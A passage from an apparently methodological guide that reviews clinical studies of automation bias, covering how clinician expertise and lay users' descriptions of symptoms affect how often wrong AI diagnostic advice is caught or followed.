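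If these averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, they understate the effect of the flawed advice, because three of the cases came with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, physicians in the flawed-advice group got about 62% of the other three right, so they followed at most 38% of the planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If those who didn't did as well as the error-free group, those who read the flawed advice misdiagnosed about half of the cases with planted errors. An evaluator should use the lower figure if e counts every answer available to users and the higher one if e counts only answers that someone reads.

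Three planted errors is also a very small sample. A different three might have been much easier or harder to catch, and recruiting more physicians would not have reduced that uncertainty.

The trial had no group without AI advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 73%, the flawed recommendations did no net harm and the sound ones raised scores by 12 points. If they would have scored 85%, the sound recommendations had no net benefit and the flawed ones lowered scores by 12 points. The result fits both possibilities. The research group's follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also gave both groups AI advice, so it doesn't show how physicians score without it.

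### Wrong information or automation bias

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected that the drop may be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's letter may also mislead a doctor, even though no automation is involved.

To test this, a trial needs another group that receives the same flawed text presented as a colleague's opinion. It also needs a group that receives no advice, to show how much each version lowers accuracy. Any difference in accuracy between the AI and colleague versions is due to the stated source.

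Existing experiments favor the objection but don't settle it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found that wrong advice on chest X-rays lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents working through written cases did not accept more incorrect suggestions after a run of correct ones. This counts against the view that people accept bad advice because the source has earned their trust. On the other side, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on algorithms than on humans, and research in which they punished machines more for the same mistakes.

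Zwaan was also one of the researchers on the Dutch referral-letter experiment, which is close to the human half of the missing comparison. The interns gave the right diagnosis 47% of the time with no suggestion, 59% with a correct one and 56% with an incorrect one. A colleague's wrong suggestion did not visibly reduce accuracy, although interns who received any suggestion considered fewer alternatives. This is only weak evidence against the objection, which implies that wrong information from a human should have misled them. With 78 answers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of several points, and interns reading a short letter may respond differently from physicians reading a fluent page of analysis.

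Even equal drops would not rule out automation bias, because people may stop checking a trusted colleague's advice too. A study should therefore also record whether users opened the drug reference or went back to the scan. That record isn't conclusive either. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed to detect the error and still followed the machine.

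What led people to act on a wrong output doesn't affect H, because the injury is the same. It does matter for choosing a remedy, since training people to distrust AI won't help much if any confident wrong statement would have misled them. It also matters for the baseline, because users who would otherwise have asked a colleague or searched the internet would have found some wrong information there too.

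### How reader studies mislead

Most reader studies contain far more AI errors than any usable product would. In both Lyell's and Qazi's experiments, participants exposed to flawed advice received it in half of their assisted cases. Average scores therefore exaggerate the effect of flawed advice in ordinary use. If flawed advice lowers scores by 28 points on the cases it affects, the average loss is 14 points when half the advice is flawed but only 1.4 when 5% is. The studies also overstate how often users catch errors, because participants who have already met one may start looking for more, whereas AHRQ, a US health research agency, warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when errors are rare. If participants are becoming wary in this way, their catch rate climbs during the session, and they usually reject more correct advice too. In that case, the first planted error each person meets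 is the best guide to ordinary use.

Participants may be careless because their mistakes can't harm a patient. Very short answer times and errors unrelated to the advice are signs of carelessness. Staal and colleagues excluded five of the 44 interns who finished because they answered in under 25 seconds. Lyell's students made 137 unrelated errors in the 324 scenarios without alerts. They also missed half of the unsafe prescriptions in those scenarios despite having a drug reference, which could mean that they didn't know enough or didn't bother to look. Low effort makes the measured catch rate lower than careful professionals would achieve, though perhaps not lower than tired ones would.

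Comparing users who got wrong advice with users who got correct advice overstates the harm from the error, because the difference also includes the benefit of correct advice. In Lyell's data, students missed 78% of unsafe prescriptions when the software wrongly gave no alert. That rate was 70 percentage points higher than for students with correct alerts and 29 points higher than for unaided students. Two signs of this problem are that a study reports no figure for unaided users and that its measured effect grows when the correct advice improves, even though the wrong advice hasn't changed.

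Participants who suspect they are being tested will check more than they would at work. Staal and colleagues told the interns that the purpose was to try out cases for teaching, and afterward asked them to guess the real one. Seven of 39 guessed it, and their accuracy was almost the same as everyone else's. Lyell and colleagues instead warned students that the alerts had occasionally been wrong and that they should always double-check. The students still obeyed 64% of the false alerts and overrode only 8% of the correct ones, which suggests that the warning did not make them suspicious of alerts in general.

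## Compare novice and experienced clinicians

Lyell's participants were medical students, Qazi's were practicing physicians and Guo's were pathologists, so the differences among their catch rates could come from the people or from the experiments. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers have to give the same wrong advice on the same cases to people with different levels of expertise. Several teams have done this, and their results appear to conflict because the teams counted different things.

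### What expertise could change

An experienced clinician often has an opinion before she has finished reading the advice. If she sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram and the software then rates it as probable cancer, the disagreement makes her look again. A beginner with no opinion of his own has no such disagreement to prompt a second look.

Experienced clinicians also know enough to check the AI's advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the software marked an infundibulum as an aneurysm. An infundibulum is a funnel-shaped widening at the root of an artery and is usually harmless, whereas an aneurysm is a bulge that can burst. A reader who knows that the two look alike can examine the shape and reject the mark, but one who has never heard of an infundibulum can only agree or guess.

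Years in medicine don't teach anyone where a particular tool fails. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested radiographers with software that did well on its developers' test images but poorly on images from a hospital. Someone who had used the software for a few months and learned how the patients turned out would have known to discount it, but a consultant with thirty years' experience who was using it for the first time would not. General courses on AI are a poor substitute for experience with the tool, since every physician in Qazi's trial had taken one and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

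Researchers rarely measure expertise directly. They usually record years in practice, skill at the task or familiarity with AI tools, and a person can be high on one and low on another. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, experienced doctors who were not radiologists read 75.7% of chest X-rays correctly without help, while radiologists with little experience managed 68.8%, so ranking these readers by specialty alone would have put the less accurate group first.

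Familiarity with older tools can also mislead clinicians. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, recorded experience of reading separately from experience of AI tools, because a senior radiologist had told the researchers that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection software. A radiologist with that history may catch more of the software's errors only because she ignores it, and she will then reject its correct advice too.

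### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

The best-known comparison is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next about a breast image. The researchers chose a category to show beside each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. As mentioned earlier, the first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

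| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 129.6 months |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Pull of suggestions that were too high (bias score) | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

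(The group sizes and reading times come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) credits the last group with more than 15 years of experience on average. As 129.6 months is less than 11 years, the longer figure presumably includes work other than mammography.)

When the AI's suggestions were correct, a decade of practice made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy. An evaluator who tested only correct suggestions would have concluded that all three groups were equally safe. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

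The beginners' ratings fit the idea that they had no initial judgment of their own to defend. According to Diagnostic Imaging, their median rating was nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill.

These shares of correct ratings are minimum values for the catch rate, c. The BI-RADS scale has several categories, so a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose a wrong one.

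They also don't show how much the wrong suggestions reduced each group's accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. Suppose the beginners would have scored 40% alone and the very experienced readers 75%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered the beginners' accuracy by about 20 points and the very experienced readers' by about 30, even though the beginners still made more errors.

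*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compares readers at three levels of experience. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI, and on some of the scans the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 of 30 both with and without the software.

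Without the software, the beginners did as well on these scans as the veterans. The software's false marks swayed the beginners but not the veterans. With 30 readings per group, the exact size of this difference is uncertain, but a difference in starting accuracy can't explain it.

### Specialists and other physicians

Dratsch's participants were all radiologists. Gaube and colleagues, who showed that wrong advice is equally damaging whether it is labeled as human or AI, also compared specialties. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, with accurate advice in six and inaccurate advice in two.

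Among the radiologists, 28% diagnosed both of the badly advised cases correctly and 28% got both wrong, so the remaining 44% must have got one right. On average, they diagnosed 50% of these cases correctly. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right, 42% got both wrong and 41% got one right, for an average of 38%. The radiologists were therefore more accurate when given bad advice, by about 12 percentage points.

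Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and other clinicians' was about 38 points higher. The quality of the advice mattered about as much to the radiologists as to the others, although the radiologists were more accurate overall.

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both badly advised cases wrong "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify physicians whom a hospital should keep away from the software. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each of these cases wrong, luck alone would leave 25% with both wrong and 25% with both right, close to what the researchers observed. That may also be why no trait they recorded, including years of experience, predicted who was susceptible, even though more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall.

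The specialists' ratings of the advice were a poor guide to how they used it. They rated it lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label made no clear difference to their accuracy. They also lowered their ratings for inaccurate advice by more than twice as much as the other physicians did. Many of them evidently sensed that something was wrong, yet as a group they still misdiagnosed half of the cases with inaccurate advice.

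### Students and trainees

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical placements. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. A third of the students received no explanation, a third received a correct one, and a third received a misleading one that often argued from true premises to a false conclusion.

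According to *Study*, a news report on the trial (Solan, 2026), students with no explanation chose the right answer 21% of the time, those with correct explanations 23%, and those with misleading explanations 9%. In the misled group, 70% of wrong answers, or 64% of all answers (0.91 × 0.70), were the option the explanation had promoted. Students without explanations chose the same options about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25).

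The misled students' catch rate was therefore about 36%, four times their share of right answers, because many who rejected the false option chose a different wrong one. In a clinic, such a student would have avoided the software's error but made another, and the patient might be no better off. An evaluator who counts the avoided error in c also needs to count the student's own mistake when comparing the tool with no tool.

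Loss of accuracy is a misleading measure of influence over people who know very little, because they have little accuracy to lose. The students' accuracy fell by 12 points, from 21% to 9%, compared with 40 points in Gaube's experiment, but they started at about the level that guessing would produce if each question had five options. The share who chose the promoted option is a better measure, and it more than tripled.

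It is harder to see why the correct explanations didn't help, since students who believe whatever they read should have gained a great deal from them. Perhaps the misleading explanations, which the researchers wrote to be plausible, were more persuasive than the correct ones. Teng and colleagues conclude that for such students the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit of true ones. The experiment is good evidence that a persuasive false argument can mislead beginners, but weaker evidence about the balance of harm and benefit, because a system whose correct explanations were easier to use might have produced a different balance.

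Both kinds of explanation raised the students' average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students in the misled group were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a supervisor who relies on students to speak up when unsure would get little warning of their mistakes.

Rainey and colleagues compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked at three sets of bone X-rays, drawn from 21, and decided whether anything was abnormal, first alone and then after seeing the software's output. The software was right on only 12 of the 21. On the nine it got wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, both groups improved by similar amounts, 13.0 and 14.7 points.

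Because the question had only two possible answers, anyone whose final answer was wrong on those nine agreed with the software, so final accuracy on them is also the share of its errors that participants caught. The 49.4% and 64.3% are averages over examinations. Counting every answer equally gives 26 of 53 correct (49%) for the students and 22 of 39 (56%) for the radiographers, which halves the gap. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and 43% of participants viewed the images on a phone.

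The clearer result is that students reported changing their answer after seeing the software's diagnosis more often than radiographers did (32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3%). This helped the students when the software was right.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report the sharpest contrast. Their software underlines behaviors relevant to autism in a child's records and suggests whether the child meets the criteria. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training made the right decision 0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for clinicians who had finished training.

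Those percentages represent zero of four decisions and four of six. If training made no difference, all four correct decisions would still come from the trained clinicians about 7% of the time. The wrong suggestions also came from only two cases, and in one of them the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. With the software off, three of four trainees judged that case correctly and neither of the two trained clinicians did. That result isn't good evidence against medical training, and the opposite result should be read with the same caution.

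### When experience predicts little

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists and did not find that experience determined who benefited from an AI tool, although one might expect it to if beginners follow wrong advice more often. The radiologists estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely each of 15 findings was to be present on a chest X-ray. Their error was the distance between that estimate and a reference value.

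AI assistance made some radiologists better and others worse. Its effect on their average error ranged from an improvement of 1.4 points to a deterioration of 1.3, while their errors without it ranged from about 6 to 14 points. When Yu and colleagues split the radiologists in half by how much they had benefited, the effect of AI assistance differed by 0.83 points between the halves. They then tried to predict the halves from years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and experience with AI tools. The half predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the other half by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.32, so experience might still have had a modest effect, but it did not help identify who should get the tool.

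Radiologists' skill, measured by their errors without AI, also predicted the benefit poorly. Yu and colleagues describe how chance can mislead any evaluator into seeing a stronger relationship. A radiologist who has bad luck on her unaided readings will look unskilled, and when her luck returns to normal on the assisted readings, the software will seem to have helped her. When the researchers calculated skill and benefit from the same cases, each additional point of unaided error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit. They could no longer distinguish the relationship from zero when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another.

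Other studies differ on how experience affects the gain from AI help. In Guo and colleagues' lung-pathology trial, accuracy rose by 12.5 points among pathologists with less than five years in the subspecialty and by 4.4 points among those with more. In *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, AI help raised accuracy by 8.5 points in both low-experience groups and by 7.9 points in both high-experience groups, so the gain hardly depended on experience or specialty. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a systematic review of studies on chest scans and X-rays, lists several studies in which the less experienced gained most and a smaller number in which the more experienced gained most.

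An aid could even hinder strong readers more than weak ones. A weak reader would probably miss a difficult cancer with or without the software, but a strong reader who would have found it alone may be reassured when the software doesn't mark it. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study of ten professional breast-screening readers in Britain. When they worked alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with it. These figures show that professionals can lose accuracy, but not whether the best of them lose the most.

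### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all advice, right and wrong, whereas Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy on wrong advice separately. Experience can change one a great deal and the other hardly at all. Suppose right advice raises beginners' accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, while for experts the figures are 8 and 10. If 5% of the advice is wrong:

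- beginners: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5 points gained
- experts: 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 10 = 7.1 points gained

The two groups benefit about equally, although wrong advice hurts beginners four times as much. If 30% of the advice is wrong, as in the last 40 of Dratsch's mammograms, then on balance beginners lose 5 points and experts gain 2.6. A study of net benefit can therefore find no effect of experience with an accurate system and a large effect with an inaccurate one, even if users behave identically with both.

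The same problem explains most of the apparent gap between Dratsch's radiologists and Guo's pathologists. Dratsch's beginners were wrong on 80% of the badly advised mammograms, while the pathologists gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total. Guo and colleagues count these 12 as strict harm. But the pathologists rarely saw a wrong prediction. In 93 readings, or 1.8% of all assisted readings, their final diagnosis matched one. If Dratsch's suggestions had been wrong equally rarely, the beginners would also have given a wrong rating after bad advice in about 1.8% of readings.

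The remaining difference is that most of the pathologists' 93 errors would probably have happened anyway, while Dratsch's design can't show how many of the radiologists' errors would have.

The same trial provides little evidence on whether seniority protects against those 12 conversions, because there are too few to compare. If junior and senior pathologists were equally prone to them, a split as uneven as nine to three would arise by chance about one time in seven. The juniors' larger gain in accuracy isn't evidence on this point, because it comes overwhelmingly from cases in which the AI was right.

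Beginners also look safer when harm is measured as a share of all cases rather than as a share of cases where the AI was wrong. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI help led inexperienced residents to abandon a right diagnosis in 1.5% of patients and to correct a wrong one in 4.1%. This is a net gain, but the 1.5% can't be converted into a catch rate, the share of AI errors that residents caught, without knowing how many patients the AI got wrong.

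How much experience can help also depends on which errors a study includes. Experience can help more when researchers plant an error in an easy case than when the system fails mostly on slides that pathologists also misread without AI, as in Guo's trial.

Natural errors don't always follow this pattern, though. Rainey's participants, working alone, did better on the examinations that the software got wrong (62% correct) than on those it got right (49%). The software misread only nine examinations, so the difference could be chance, but an evaluator can easily check for it by comparing the system's mistakes with clinicians' unaided answers on the same cases. An expert's independent judgment is more useful when clinicians and the system share fewer mistakes.

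How plausible an error is can matter more than who reads it. Solan reports that on the questions with the most persuasive false explanations, 82% of the misled students chose the promoted option, compared with 18% of students who had no explanation. On the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%. So the same students were twice as likely to follow one kind of error as another. In Dratsch's experiment, ten years of practice made a smaller difference than that. (If Teng and colleagues sorted the questions by how many students fell for them, some of the contrast is built in.)

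Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern among physicians. Two of their eight cases depended on spotting abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers of X-rays are known to miss things. On those cases, physicians did much better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. Wrong advice is most dangerous when it involves a blind spot common in the profession, because experienced readers may have it too.

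### What a job title tells an evaluator

The most useful figure to compare when estimating c is the share of final answers that were wrong when the advice was wrong. This share is an upper limit on 1 − c, and all the experiments that compared levels of experience allow at least a rough estimate of it.

| Experiment | Less experienced | More experienced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, chest X-rays | 62% | 50% | 1.3 |
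| Rainey and colleagues, bone X-rays | 51% | 36% | 1.4 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 80% | 55% | 1.5 |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, false marks | 77% | 37% | 2.1 |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism referrals | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 3.0 |

Excluding Leroy's ten decisions, the less experienced clinicians were wrong in the end 1.3 to 2.1 times as often as the experienced ones. The hypothetical novices at the start acted on four times as many wrong answers as the experts, which is too pessimistic for trainees. That ratio may better fit people with no medical training, since the effect of persuasive AI explanations fell sharply with clinical training in the dermatology study that Columbia DBMI describes.

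The right-hand column shows that specialists ended up wrong in between about a third and a little over half of the cases with wrong advice. None of these experiments supports setting c at 90% in a risk file because the system is "used by specialists." A value near 50% is a more defensible starting point for wrong advice on images, and it should be lower if the system's errors occur in cases that specialists also find hard.

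Job titles are more informative about what happens after the decision. A resident's reading often goes to a senior colleague, while a specialist's may go straight to the patient's surgeon. If residents act on 80% of wrong suggestions and a supervisor stops half of the resulting mistakes, 40% of the wrong suggestions get through. If specialists act on 55% and nobody reviews their work, all of those get through, so the more expert group does more harm per wrong output. The supervisor's success rate here is invented, but Leape's hospital data showed how much depends on whether anyone is left to check. An evaluator should ask who reviews each group's decisions and whether the reviewer sees the same AI advice, because a supervisor who reads the wrong suggestion first may be no more independent than the resident.

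A job title is least informative about individual clinicians. It doesn't show whether a radiologist reads mammograms daily or twice a year, or whether she has ever seen this system fail. A hospital could ask about both, and it could test its own staff on the system's known errors. Such a test works for a department but rarely for one person, because estimating a single clinician's catch rate to within ten percentage points takes almost 100 wrong outputs. The physicians in Gaube's study each saw two.

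## Measure patients and other users without medical training separately

Everyone in the experiments on expertise had at least begun medical training, so none of their catch rates applies to a patient managing his insulin at home. He knows less than a medical student, and he also writes the question himself, chooses which symptoms to mention, and decides what to do with the reply without anyone to review his decision. Any of these steps can go wrong even if the system's medical knowledge is sound. An evaluator therefore needs new estimates of e and m for patients, as well as of c.

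### Judging moles with an AI's help

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 people with no medical background. (This is the dermatology study that Columbia DBMI describes; *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.) Each person looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They judged every photograph twice, once with an AI system's prediction and once without. The predictions were the system's own, but the researchers picked the photographs so that everyone saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 83.3%.

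The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four versions of the tool. One showed only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Each of the others added a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

| What came with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
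|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

Across all versions, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations helped most when the system was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. In one case, the system mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and its explanation cited a standard warning sign, that one half of the mole did not match the other. The mole did look irregular, so a reader who knew nothing else about melanoma had no reason to object. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

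As in Rainey's experiment, there were only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy on the photographs the system got wrong is also their catch rate. If people working alone were as accurate on those photographs as on the rest, participants caught about 49% of the errors with written explanations and about 55% with the confidence level only. Random guessing would catch 50%. The true figures may be lower, because photographs that mislead the system may also be hard for people.

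### Where lay users break even

The last column of the table shows how accurate the system would have to be before it did as much good as harm. If a is the share of its predictions that are right, then for people reading written explanations the two effects cancel when

13.4a = 21.1(1 − a)

so a = 21.1/34.5, or about 61%. At the system's actual accuracy of 83.3%, the same arithmetic gives a net gain of about 7.7 points, which matches the gain that Xu and colleagues measured.

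The break-even point is almost the same for all four versions because the written explanations increased the gain and the loss in similar proportion. The explanations therefore increase the benefit of a good tool and the harm from a bad one.

The 61% break-even point is based on two assumptions. The first is that people would trust a tool that is wrong four times in ten as much as they trusted one that was wrong one time in six. They might trust it less, but only if they found out about its mistakes, and patients often don't. The second is that a less accurate system would fail on the same sort of photographs. It would probably make more mistakes on easy ones, where people are usually right by themselves and wrong advice can therefore mislead more of them, which would raise the break-even point.

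A bigger problem is that the calculation counts all wrong answers equally. Mistaking a mole for a melanoma leads to a needless appointment, but mistaking a melanoma for a mole may leave a cancer untreated. With the tool, accuracy on moles rose by 11.1 points. Since moles made up about half of the photographs and overall accuracy rose by 6.1 points, accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about 1 point. At 83% accuracy, the tool was already close to the point where it would no longer help users catch cancers.

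The 61% figure doesn't apply to other tasks either, because the gains and losses behind it come from a choice between two labels. Someone who asks an open question can go wrong in many more ways. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* puts the accuracy of chatbots on everyday health questions at nearly 76%, but that number can't be judged against the 61%.

### Physicians and students on a harder task

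Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. The physicians saw a photograph and typed in their three most likely diagnoses, with an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases. Working alone, they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. The AI system, which was right on about 79% of the cases, raised this rate by 21.5 percentage points. When the system was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 percentage points at most.

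Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist the AI's errors, but the physicians, like Teng's medical students, had little accuracy to lose. Their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't have fallen by 21 points. The lay participants started at about 70%, so following bad advice usually meant giving up a right answer. The researchers also warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

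Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They call participants "deferential" if they gave right answers only on cases where the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). Participants with experience of skin disease were also less likely to be deferential.

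Both groups did the same task, so its difficulty can't explain this gap, and the result supports the idea that clinical experience protects users. The protection looks modest, though, and some of the gap may not be deference, because a student who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong through ignorance would also count as deferential.

The student comparison doesn't cover patients, because no lay person attempted the physicians' task and no physician judged the moles. So this experiment can't show whether patients act on more wrong answers than physicians do, or how many more.

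Zewe also reports that the users who deferred most were the worst at the task without help, and quotes Xu's conclusion that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most easily misled. Among the lay participants, those labeled deferential scored 65.8% without help and the others scored 72.5%. Part of this gap comes from the label itself, which depends on each person's final answers to the two wrongly predicted photographs. People who got those two wrong without help would tend to get them wrong again. A 40-point gap on those two would by itself produce the full 6.7-point gap across all twelve.

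The researchers also varied the order of the advice. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw the prediction first and then reconsidered after it was hidden. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was on average 8.4 points higher when the prediction came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians with written explanations, it was 19 points higher. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of version and order, with only about 19 in each, so that difference amounts to three or four people. The result raises doubt that physicians' resistance holds when a product shows its answer immediately, but the groups are too small to estimate how much of it they lose.

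### Facts that never reach the model

Unlike the people judging moles, someone who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested what happens when people do this. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Participants then chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

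When the researchers gave the models the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. So in about a quarter of cases, the model could name a relevant condition from the full text but didn't in conversation, and in at least another third, the model named one but the participant's final answer didn't include one.

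Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to explain the first loss. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which led to narrow replies. The models also contributed to the failures. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

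A doctor makes up for a patient's incomplete account by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), a paper on facts that patients don't know to mention, cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes a chatbot built to ask questions too, which 130 people rated more helpful than the model it was based on. Those ratings don't show whether the participants made better decisions.

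The first loss means that an evaluator can't measure the error rate e once and reuse it for every group, because patients write different questions from doctors. If an output counts as wrong when it names no relevant condition, e was about 5% on the doctors' full scenarios and about 31% in conversations with the public. Using the 5% figure for patients would understate the number of wrong outputs about sixfold, even before accounting for the catch rate.

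### Right answers that people didn't use

Judging by the conversations, the second loss seems to have occurred because participants couldn't tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones, not because they stubbornly ignored good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, barely better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

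Where these cases belong in the formula depends on what the evaluator counts as one output. If a reply counts as correct whenever it contains a relevant condition, a user who picks a wrong suggestion from it has misread a correct output, and the case belongs in m. If each suggestion counts as a separate output, the same user has followed a wrong output, and the case belongs in 1 − c. Either method works as long as the evaluator uses the same one for e.

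Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. The first was 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. The second was a simulated patient, a language model that was given the scenario, exchanged messages with the model being tested and then answered the same questions as the human participants.

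The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The scenarios they found hard were not reliably the ones people found hard, and for naming conditions there was no relationship at all. This is probably because a language model playing a patient describes symptoms in an orderly way and then recognizes the right diagnosis when it appears in the reply. The human participants had trouble with both, so the simulation leaves out most of what the experiment was meant to measure.

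### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now long out of date. Greater medical knowledge alone would not change the result much, because the models had little left to gain. If a perfect model replaced one that names a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, and the same proportion were still lost in conversation, participants' results would rise from 34.5% to about 36%. To improve them much further, a newer model would have to handle the conversation differently, such as by asking for missing symptoms or recommending one clear course of action. Current models may well do this better, but measuring the improvement requires an experiment with real users.

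AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a larger trial, with 6,360 participants and a listed completion date of July 2025. According to the registry summary on Syfrah, lay people made a first guess without help and then used either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. That design would separate what the tool adds from what people already know. The team does not appear to have published its results.

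### When a right answer leads to a wrong step

Suppose this time the AI correctly tells the man with diabetes that his blood sugar is probably low and that he should take some sugar at once. He eats a chocolate bar. Its fat slows sugar absorption, so he gets worse while believing he has followed the advice.

Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe an experiment that comes close to measuring m, the rate of such mistakes, which their team published in *JAMA Dermatology* in April 2026. The team showed 2,345 people photographs and medical histories of real skin cases and asked them to imagine the cases were their own. A control group researched the cases with ordinary tools such as web searches. A second group used a prototype AI tool that showed three to seven possible conditions, each with textbook pictures and general information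 about symptoms and treatment. A third group saw the same display with conditions chosen by a panel of dermatologists, so it worked like an AI that is always right.

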